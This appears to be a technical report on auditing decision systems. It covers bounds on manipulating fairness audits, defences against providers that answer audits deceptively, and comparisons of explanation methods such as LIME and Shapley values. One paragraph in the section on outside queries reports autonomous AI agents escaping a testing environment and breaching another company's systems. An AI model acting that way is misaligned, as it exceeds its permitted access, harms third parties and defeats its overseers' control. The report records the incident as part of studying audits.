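
The guarantee in question is what Yan and Zhang call manipulation-proofness. After the audit, the provider may replace its model with any other that gives the same answers to the audited cases. The auditor wants to know how far the gap could move. If the auditor has checked a share s₁ of one group and s₀ of the other, the possible gaps span a range of

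2 − s₁ − s₀

If an auditor checks 100 applicants from each of two groups of 500, the other 80% of each group could receive any answer. Each group's approval rate can therefore vary by 80 percentage points, and the gap between the two rates by 160. The size of these ranges depends only on the share of each group checked, not on which applicants the auditor picks.

The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is finite, that answers are yes or no, and that the auditor knows which of two groups each input belongs to. It also assumes that the provider gives the same answer if an audited query is repeated. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, but if that type can fit any pattern, the auditor is no better off than one who does not know the type.

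Despite this theorem, random sampling can still measure the current model, and a random sample of 400 per group still has the 6.9-point margin calculated above. The theorem is also compatible with Hartmann and colleagues' results, which concern estimating the present gap in systems that tend to treat similar texts similarly.

Few real models can fit every possible input, so Godinot and colleagues extended the argument to models that can memorise a limited number of arbitrary answers and remain accurate elsewhere. This extension gives only a minimum for the remaining range. They also tested four common types of model with 500 combinations of settings, checking 10% of each of three datasets. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons (simple neural networks) left the provider little room to change the gap. On two of the three datasets, decision trees and boosted trees could fit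 almost any labels and left the provider nearly the maximum room. An auditor can therefore expect to certify more about a bank that must use a simple scorecard.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much the gap can grow after an audit of limited size. Let N be the number of people whose answers the provider could reverse to widen the gap, namely refused members of the favoured group and approved members of the other. If the auditor checks B people and the larger group has s_max members, a provider with an unrestricted model can always increase the gap by at least

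(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if B exceeds N. With 500 men and 500 women, and approval rates of 60% and 50%, there are 200 refused men and 250 approved women, so N is 450. After an audit of 100 people, the provider can still widen the gap by (450 − 100) / 500, or 70 points. To reduce that figure to zero, the auditor would have to check 450 of the 1,000 people, and exactly the right ones. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size.

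An auditor who concentrates on those 450 people gets an unrepresentative sample, however. Verma and colleagues therefore consider an auditor whose sample must also have nearly the same gap as the whole population, within a tolerance α. If the sample contains equal numbers from each group, the bound becomes

(N − (B/2)(1 + t)) / s₀

where t is the original gap plus α and s₀ is the size of the favoured group. With a tolerance of two points, the provider in the example can widen the gap by about 79 points instead of 70. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the actual changes stayed below the theoretical figures, because these models cannot produce every pattern of answers. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

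All these limits arise because the provider can replace the model. If version attestation could prove that the audited model was still in use, an auditor could rely on the ordinary margin of error. Repeating the audit at unannounced times is a weaker substitute, and it works only if the provider does not recognise the queries.

### When the provider answers an audit differently

A provider may recognise an audit and give it better answers than ordinary users get. The measured gap may then be precise but wrong, and a larger sample does not correct it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches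 and removed the adverts the regulators would have found. Their searches therefore gave a false impression of how well the company was policing scams.

Providers can change an audit's result by altering very few answers. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, altering two is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. Providers can also make some explanation methods produce misleading results, so a reassuring explanation is not conclusive.

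A regulator who has to announce an audit or use a special interface often cannot disguise test queries as ordinary traffic. Researchers have proposed other defences for these cases, each relying on something the provider does not know or control.

### Checking answers against private data

An auditor who knows the right answers to some queries can check whether the provider's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses an auditor who holds a labelled dataset and flags the provider if its answers disagree with the labels too often.

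The auditor must keep the data private, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection. The analysis also assumes that the honest model would pass the accuracy check, which rules out false accusations by definition, but in practice the auditor has to choose the error threshold without seeing the honest model.

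Under these assumptions, the chance of detection depends on the number of queries and on two distances, δ and τ. δ is how far the auditor's labels are from the nearest set of answers with no gap, and τ is how far the provider's answers may differ from the labels before the auditor objects. If δ equals τ, the auditor always detects a provider that has made its answers perfectly fair. If δ is zero, the labels have no gap and the auditor never detects the manipulation, because removing the gap from the answers brings them closer to the labels and makes them look more plausible than the honest answers. The exact probability also assumes that every model within the threshold is equally likely, because an outsider has no better information.

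The experiments used celebrity photographs and US census records from Minnesota. Providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, often the whole original gap. The researchers then set the threshold using the best accuracy they could achieve on each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. In one of the four settings shown, recognising whether a person was smiling, the gap a provider could hide fell towards zero. In the other three, providers could still hide some of the gap even in large audits. The smiling task is relatively easy, so an honest provider's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Credit decisions are unlikely to be so clear-cut, since even a good model will often be wrong about who repays.

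### Hiding which queries count

A provider can easily protect itself only if it knows which answers the auditor will use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues hide this from the provider with a protocol that uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which entry was fetched.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
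2. The provider records its answer to every candidate and commits to those answers cryptographically, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor secretly retrieves the answers to a random subset and calculates the gap.

The auditor also needs some "canaries", cases whose true answers it has obtained elsewhere, for instance through the provider's public service. If the provider has altered m of the n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance that at least one reveals the manipulation is

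1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With 400 ordinary audit queries, two altered answers and q = 0.8, five canaries would catch the provider only 2% of the time, and fifty would catch it 18% of the time. Under the new protocol, n becomes the number of candidates, and the provider has to alter answers throughout that larger set.

The researchers calculated what would happen if a provider tried to hide half its gap in seven settings drawn from three datasets. For race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the provider would alter 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. For gender in a credit-card dataset it rose from 20% to 36%, and for language in a hate-speech dataset from 1.5% to 2.8%. The last figure is low because the gap was tiny and one group made up only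 8% of the cases.

These percentages are calculated from the formulas rather than measured in trials against a provider. They also assume that the provider corrects the answers by more than the rules require, to be reasonably sure that an unknown subset will pass. The paper derives a number of changes that would be enough for this, but does not prove that it is the minimum. A provider willing to accept roughly an even chance of failure could alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would then be no more likely to expose it. A more certain benefit is that the provider can no longer fix exactly the cases that the auditor will examine.

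The cryptography is practical. Retrieving one answer took about a millisecond from the smallest database tested and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. But the provider still knows the whole candidate set and can treat it differently from ordinary traffic. If the candidates do not resemble real users, passing the audit is also weak evidence of how the system treats real users.

### Sharing an audit among several parties

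Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups may each hold a few realistic cases that they cannot share. Biswas and colleagues propose that they query the system separately and exchange only the number of cases and the number of positive answers for each of two groups. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups as a single audit of all the cases.

Averaging each party's own estimate of the gap would not work. In a test with 20 honest auditors, the middle 90% of their individual estimates spanned 0.14 when they held similar cases and 1.81 when their cases were very different. Some auditors found a gap in the opposite direction from the true one.

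Sharing creates a new risk, because one of the auditors may secretly be working for the provider and report invented totals. In a simple exchange, two dishonest auditors among 22 could make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. The proposed system, Auditopus, therefore runs in rounds with a fixed number of queries. Each auditor compares every other auditor's latest totals with that auditor's own earlier ones. If S measures how far the new totals depart from the old in standard deviations, they receive a weight of

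1 / (1 + S)²

A departure of three standard deviations reduces the weight to one sixteenth. Honest auditors with unusual cases keep most of their influence as long as their results are consistent over time. Methods that discard outliers would tend to remove these auditors.

Auditopus assumes that organisers vet the participants, that dishonest auditors do not coordinate with each other, and that the honest auditors' cases together represent the population. It also assumes that the provider answers auditors' queries like ordinary traffic because it cannot tell the two apart. Auditopus therefore protects against dishonest auditors but does not test whether the provider is cheating.

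Biswas and colleagues tested Auditopus on a Llama model that guessed occupations from biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. They counted an attack as successful if the final estimate of the gap was within five points of zero, even though the model was unfair. Without a defence, 97% of attacks succeeded. Taking the median of the auditors' approval rates reduced this to 24%, and Auditopus reduced it to 3%. With 19 dishonest auditors, or 49% of the total, no attack on Auditopus succeeded when the true gap was 15 or 27 points, but 20% did when it was six points, because a small error was then enough to change the verdict. The simulated attackers kept adjusting their totals to cancel out the honest ones, which is the behaviour Auditopus is designed to detect. A dishonest auditor with steadier reports might be harder to detect, but would also be less able to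 change the result.

Ajarra and Basu propose that a single auditor can also use repetition, by asking several similar questions and taking the most common answer. This works if similar cases usually receive the same answer and the probability that the provider alters each response is far enough below one half to allow for natural variation between the cases. In one test on COMPAS data, where each response had a 40% chance of being altered, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But the result comes from five runs, and the method would fail if a provider altered most of its answers.

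### When outside queries are not enough

Access to a model's internals matters more for detecting altered answers than for measuring a gap. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. The task was again artificial, with 1,500 small classifiers, but the result suggests that an auditor who doubts the provider's honesty should ask for access to internals, not only a larger query budget.

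Sometimes investigators cannot even query the system. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not measure for themselves how often it would repeat this behaviour.

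## Finding which inputs drove a decision

Test queries can show that a lender approves fewer women than men, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know what in her own file was responsible. Investigators have four main methods for this, all of which can work from the system's outputs alone: local linear fits, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and global surrogate models. They often give different answers about the same decision because "responsible" can mean several things.

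A small example shows how they differ. A lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income is sufficient and her debt is low. Half the applicants have sufficient income and half have low debt, independently of each other, so the lender approves one in four. The applicant in this example meets both conditions and gets the loan. In the formulas below, 1 means that a condition holds or that the lender approves, and 0 means the opposite.

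### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a system with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It has four steps:

1. Create many variants of the case by changing some of its inputs at random. For a text, this means deleting words.
2. Send each variant z to the system and record the output f(z).
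3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance D from the original case x. The usual weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
4. Find the linear formula g with the smallest weighted error, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², using only as many inputs as a reader can take in.

The slopes of g are the explanation. The loan rule has only four possible cases, and if they all have the same weight, the best formula is

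g = −0.25 + 0.5 × income + 0.5 × low debt

Both slopes are 0.5. The formula gives the applicant 0.75 instead of 1, because a sum cannot reproduce a rule that requires both conditions. The formula's squared errors add up to 0.25, compared with 0.75 for a formula that always predicts the average, so it explains two thirds of the variance.

The slopes depend on the neighbourhood width, σ, as well as on the lender. If each changed input cuts a variant's weight to a quarter, both slopes rise to 0.8 and the formula explains 89% of the weighted variance. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the slopes approach 1, since this applicant would lose the loan if she failed either condition. A LIME result is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its neighbourhood width.

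Because the variants are random, two runs can also give different explanations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks, along with having to choose how many inputs the formula may use. In its test on artificial data, explanations based on Shapley values were more stable than LIME's.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was 94% accurate at distinguishing online posts about Christianity from those about atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the linear formula fits, because some systems behave too irregularly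 for any linear formula to match them, even close to a single case.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the system's output for this applicant and its average output. Let v(S) be the output one would expect if one knew only the inputs in the set S. With n inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

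φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In other words, reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when input i appears, and average this over all possible orders.

Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects an output of 0.25. Learning that her income is sufficient raises this to 0.5, and learning that her debt is also low raises it to 1. Income therefore adds 0.25 if it is learned first and 0.5 if it is learned second, an average of 0.375. Debt gets the same value by the same argument, and the baseline and the two values add up to the applicant's output (0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1).

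Only this way of dividing the difference has all four properties that *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes. The values add up to the whole difference, and inputs with interchangeable effects get equal values. An input that never changes v gets zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. But these properties do not determine what the applicant should be compared with. If the comparison is with a single applicant who fails both conditions, rather than with the average, the baseline is 0 and each value is 0.5.

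An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of inputs, which means more than a million sets for 20 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient exact method for all cases. Investigators therefore estimate the values by sampling:

1. Pick a random order of the inputs and a random ordinary applicant.
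2. Replace that person's values with those of the applicant under investigation, one at a time in the chosen order, and query the system after each replacement.
3. Credit each input with the change in output that followed its replacement.
4. Repeat with new orders and new people, and average the credits.

For the loan rule, 1,000 rounds give each value a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. Each round takes one more query than there are inputs, so 1,000 rounds with 20 inputs need 21,000 queries. SHAP, the most widely used software for this purpose, includes several approximations. One of them, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear formula as LIME does, but its weights make the slopes equal the Shapley values (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

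### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as "with €4,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They look for the altered case x′ that minimises

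λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original case. A larger λ puts more emphasis on reaching the desired output, so the search raises λ until the output is close enough.

In the loan example, the applicant would have been refused if she had had either insufficient income or high debt. These two counterfactuals are equally far from her file, and the method provides no basis for preferring one.

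When inputs are numerical, the nearest counterfactual depends on how the investigator measures distance. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant it would have accepted with either €4,000 more income or €3,000 less debt. In euros, the change in debt is smaller. But Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If income typically varies by €10,000 and debt by €2,000, the distances are 0.4 and 1.5, so the change in income is nearer. Neither measure reflects whether the applicant could make the change.

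Anyone who can query the system can verify a counterfactual by submitting the altered file and checking whether the decision changes. It is harder to show that no smaller change would have been enough. An investigator who alters one input at a time will miss any change that requires altering two together, and 20 inputs form 190 pairs. The Court of Justice suggested a broadly counterfactual explanation in the Austrian credit case.

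### Why the three answers differ

| Method | Result for the approved applicant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | Slope of 0.5 for each input | The average effect of changing one input, over both values of the other |
| Shapley values | 0.375 for each input | Each input's share of the difference between this applicant and the average |
| Counterfactuals | Insufficient income, or high debt | The smallest changes that would have reversed this decision |

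All three results are correct. Having sufficient income changes the outcome by 1 for people with low debt and by 0 for everyone else, which averages 0.5. The Shapley values are smaller because they have to add up to 0.75, the difference between the applicant's output and the average.

The differences matter more for an applicant who fails both conditions. Her Shapley values are −0.125 each, and the equally weighted slopes are still 0.5. A higher income alone would not get her the loan, although either result might suggest that it would help. Only the counterfactual shows that she would need to change both inputs. However, it does not show how far she is from the average applicant, which a regulator comparing thousands of files may need more than a list of individual remedies.

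### Global surrogate models

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the system across all cases, not just those near a single case. The investigator sends the system a representative set of cases and trains the simple model on the system's answers rather than the true outcomes, so that it copies the system's mistakes too. The investigator then tests the simple model on other cases.

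Fidelity is the measure of how closely the surrogate g matches the system f. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the share of cases on which they agree. For scores, a common measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f̄ is the system's average score. A tree that asks about income and then about debt reproduces the loan rule perfectly. The linear formula from the LIME example has an R² of only two thirds, yet if it approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it agrees with the lender in all four cases.

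A high percentage can also mean very little. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with this lender 75% of the time, so investigators should compare a surrogate's fidelity with the highest fidelity possible from giving every applicant the same answer. They should also calculate fidelity separately for the groups that matter to the case. A surrogate that agrees with the system on 95% of 1,000 applicants could be wrong about every member of a group of 50. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, inputs that matter overall may not matter in a particular case, so even a good surrogate does not necessarily explain an individual decision.

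### When inputs are correlated

Suppose a lender's files record each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and the two figures always agree. The lender's model uses only the figure from the form. A surrogate model that uses only the tax return would match the lender's model on every real file, but an investigator who relied on it would identify the wrong input. To find out which figure the lender's model uses, the investigator has to submit a file in which the two differ.

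Shapley values also run into this problem, because there are two ways to calculate what one would expect when some inputs are unknown. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs from the general population, whatever the known ones are. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs:

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

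conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Assume that half of all applicants have sufficient income, that this alone decides the loan, and that the applicant qualifies.

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Form only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax return only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the form** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of the tax return** | **0** | **0.25** |

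If the two records agreed in only 90% of files, the conditional values would be 0.3 and 0.2. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) discusses a model of the same form and concludes that conditional values can mislead because they credit an input the model ignores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should depend on the question being asked. They trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of value, and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because for a linear model, an input's interventional value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction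 changes when that input is set to its average. Their other experiment used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that carried similar information.

An investigator checking whether altering the tax return would have changed the decision needs the interventional version, which gives the correct answer of no. The conditional version suits questions about information the system could be using indirectly. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) of the Bank of England recall that women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an explicit input. In such a system, the interventional value for gender would always be zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based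 explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how conditional values can help expose proxies, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

A conditional value above zero does not prove that the system uses a proxy for discrimination, since any attribute correlated with a legitimate input will get some credit. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index affected the conditional values of a model that predicted deaths without using it. They also note that a simpler way to look for proxies is to check which inputs are correlated with the sensitive attribute.

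The interventional version sends the system impossible files, such as one with a sufficient income on the form and an insufficient one on the tax return, so it has the same weakness as unrealistic matched pairs. The conditional version requires a good estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which Cickovic and Serafino consider impractical for routine work. The most common software uses the interventional version, although the original SHAP paper defined the conditional one. A report that gives "SHAP values" should therefore specify which version produced them.

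Cickovic and Serafino also measured how much correlation can distort rankings. They generated artificial datasets with 50 inputs, trained four kinds of model, and compared four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, with the true importance of each input. Across 500 repetitions, the rankings were almost perfect when the inputs were independent. When the inputs had a median correlation of only about 0.2, typical agreement with the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. But their "true" ranking came from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained models. A model may have relied on a correlated substitute for an input in the formula, and an explanation that identified the substitute would then have been right about the model.

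Retraining can change which substitute a model uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order all at once. In the paper's example, a credit model is retrained 20 times on the same data, and SHAP might rank income as the most important input in about half the versions and the debt-to-income ratio in the rest. Each ranking would be right for its own version, so the theorem does not prevent an investigator from explaining a past decision if they have the version that made it.

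Investigators can also treat the two income records as a single input. Both versions of the calculation then agree on a value of 0.5 for the pair, but the result no longer gives any information about which record the model used.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a feature attribution reveals how a model would respond to a change in an input. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals.

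Suppose an investigator uses such a score to decide between two possibilities, for example that a higher income would raise the applicant's credit score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting one of them when it is true, and specificity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the other is true, each in the worst case. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

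A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

A model with a single input, income, shows why. Completeness requires the input's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both scores are 0.6, the attribution is zero, whether the model's score rises, falls or stays flat for incomes near hers. Changing the model's scores for people with very different incomes can change the average, and therefore her attribution, without changing the scores of anyone like her. The full proof uses the same idea to construct models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but have identical attributions.

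The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously and that the model could be almost any combination of straight-line segments, as a neural network can be. It does not apply to models the investigator knows are linear, or to LIME, which is not complete. Researchers sometimes misstate the result. For example, Caraker and colleagues describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

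Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often the methods fail in practice, which a worst-case result can't show. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

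A zero attribution is therefore weak evidence that an input did not matter. *Null importance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Shapley values that divide up a model's error instead of its output. These values average an input's contribution over many sets of other inputs, so they do not always show whether removing that input from the full model would make a difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, they show that n random queries within a distance δ will detect a change of size ε with probability of at least

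1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For one input, with L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries have a 92% chance of success. For ten inputs that vary together, the number rises to roughly 20,000. The formula applies to a credit score that changes gradually, but not to a yes-or-no decision that can flip at a cut-off.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. Its method builds a new self-explaining neural network, so investigators cannot apply it to a system that somebody else has already deployed, though they can borrow the idea of scoring groups.

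*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, objects to the demand for perfect methods. It accepts many of the criticisms but treats them mainly as guidance for future research. This defence of imperfect methods is reasonable for a developer looking for bugs, who can check each lead and discard the bad ones, but it is weaker for someone who wants to use an attribution as evidence that a particular input caused a refusal.

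### The dispute over Shapley scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed that the usual Shapley scores, even when computed exactly, can give credit to inputs that are irrelevant to a decision and none to relevant ones.

Their definition of relevance comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For the approved loan applicant, the only such set contains both income and debt, so both are relevant.

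Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a simple example in which the two approaches conflict. A model has two inputs, A and B, and produces these scores:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **A = 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |

When both inputs are 1, A alone guarantees the score of 1, and B is irrelevant. But if all four cases are equally likely, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25. A's value is 0 because revealing A first raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after B lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1, and these effects cancel out. The same conflict can arise in models whose outputs vary smoothly.

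One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. In the example, someone who learned only that B was 1 would have good reason to expect a higher score, and B's Shapley value of 0.25 reflects this. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that early advocates promised that an input with no influence on a prediction would get a score of zero, and that people who rely on the scores will read them that way. The calculation is correct, but it does not support the claim that B influenced this particular result.

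The critics have since narrowed their objection. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) kept Shapley's formula but replaced v, the expected output. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problems entirely to using the expected output as v. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), from database research, also treats SHAP's averaging as one option and suggests that other measures derived from Shapley's could avoid the difficulties.

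In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. An input then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Applying this definition to the examples above gives the following results:

| Example | Usual Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loan rule: income, debt | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Model above: A, B | 0, 0.25 | 1, 0 |
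| Two income records, any combination allowed: form, tax return | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Two income records, real files only: form, tax return | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last two rows show that correlated inputs are still a problem after the correction. In real files, a sufficient income on the tax return guarantees approval just as well as one on the form, so the input the model does not use gets half the credit.

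Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs usually requires a description of the model, and can be hard even with one. Slides for a talk by Marques-Silva (2026), *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, list neural networks among the models for which such methods were ineffective in practice as of 2022. An outsider can instead check only a sample of queries, but the guarantee then means only that the sample contains no exception. If the system uses many inputs, very few sampled cases may match the applicant closely enough to test the guarantee.

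Létoffé and colleagues compared this sample-based version, called nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 combinations of model and dataset, using the same samples for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tools' average agreement on the most important inputs ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits, and was 0.21 or less in six of the 11 comparisons. They conclude that the results have essentially no correlation, which is too strong a claim for the smaller datasets. The comparison cannot show which tool is right, because the two calculate different quantities. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP.

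The corrected scores meet one basic requirement for investigating a system of unknown design. According to *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025), two classifiers that always give the same answers have the same corrected scores, even if their internal structures differ.

### Choosing a method

Different methods often disagree about real systems. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. As with measures of bias, it is safer to settle on the question first and then choose a method to match.

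| Question | Method | What to report with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a different value of this input have changed the decision? | Change it and resubmit the file | The values tried, and whether the altered file is realistic |
| What is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision? | Counterfactual search | The distance measure, the changes allowed and any equally near alternatives |
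| How does the output respond to changes near this case? | LIME | The neighbourhood width, the quality of the fit and the variation between runs |
| How does this applicant's output come to differ from the average? | Interventional Shapley values | The comparison group and the sampling error |
| Could the system be using an attribute indirectly? | Conditional Shapley values, or a check for correlated inputs | How the investigator estimated the correlations |
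| Which inputs were enough to guarantee the decision? | Abductive explanation or corrected scores | Whether the check covered all possible inputs or only a sample |
| What rule does the system appear to follow overall? | Global surrogate | Fidelity on new cases, for each relevant group and compared with a constant answer |

For a disputed decision about one person, direct changes and counterfactuals are usually the best place to start, because another investigator can repeat the queries and see the same result. If the file has hundreds of inputs, LIME or Shapley values can help narrow the search. The investigator should then confirm the highest-ranked inputs with direct queries and test some low-ranked ones, because an input with a low score may still have affected the decision.

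Investigators need to change strongly correlated inputs both together and separately. For example, a file might contain two records of income, a tax return and a form. If changing both reverses a refusal but changing only the tax return does not, the system relies on the form, perhaps in combination with the tax return. Changing only the form then shows whether it is enough by itself. If outputs for the same file vary randomly, investigators need to query each version repeatedly.

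## Investigating recommender systems

Each use of a recommender adds to the history it draws on to choose what to show next, so an investigator can't resubmit the same case with one entry changed, as with a loan file. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained TikTok accounts to receive cooking videos and then scrolled through 200 more videos on each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed on accounts that kept watching the cooking videos and 16% on accounts that skipped them. An investigator measuring a feed can therefore change its contents by watching or skipping videos.

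The content available to recommend also changes. If one account runs on Monday and another on Friday, their feeds may differ because of Thursday's news. Posts also disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes test accounts that recorded TikTok and Instagram feeds around elections in 2024 and 2025. When the researchers later looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research interfaces, they could not retrieve some of them because of deletions, moderation and changed privacy settings. Investigators should save the content itself on the day, not just a link.

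Investigators can study a feed from outside in three main ways. They can run their own accounts, record what real users see, or randomly assign real users to different feeds.

| Method | What the investigator controls | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | The account's whole history | How the recommender responds to particular behaviour | The accounts are usually new and do not act like people |
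| Recorded feeds of real users | Nothing | What people actually see | The platform's choices are mixed up with the users' own |
| Randomised experiment on real users | One setting, or the order of posts | What a feed does to the people who see it | Participants may not comply, and outsiders can make only some changes |

### Building a test account

Anything left over from an earlier run can affect the next one, so investigators try to give each sock-puppet account a clean start. The YouTube audit in *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used each simulated user only once and ran them on machines in Kyrgyzstan, the country it was studying.

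The account then has to show an interest in something. On Instagram, following people can be enough. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) used four accounts that did nothing except follow either Democratic or Republican politicians. Each account's feed came to consist mainly of posts from its own side. This is expected for posts by the politicians it followed, but the suggested posts changed too. Browsing elsewhere on the web might also affect recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) tested this with simulated users that read 20 news articles of a given political leaning and then opened YouTube's homepage without logging in.

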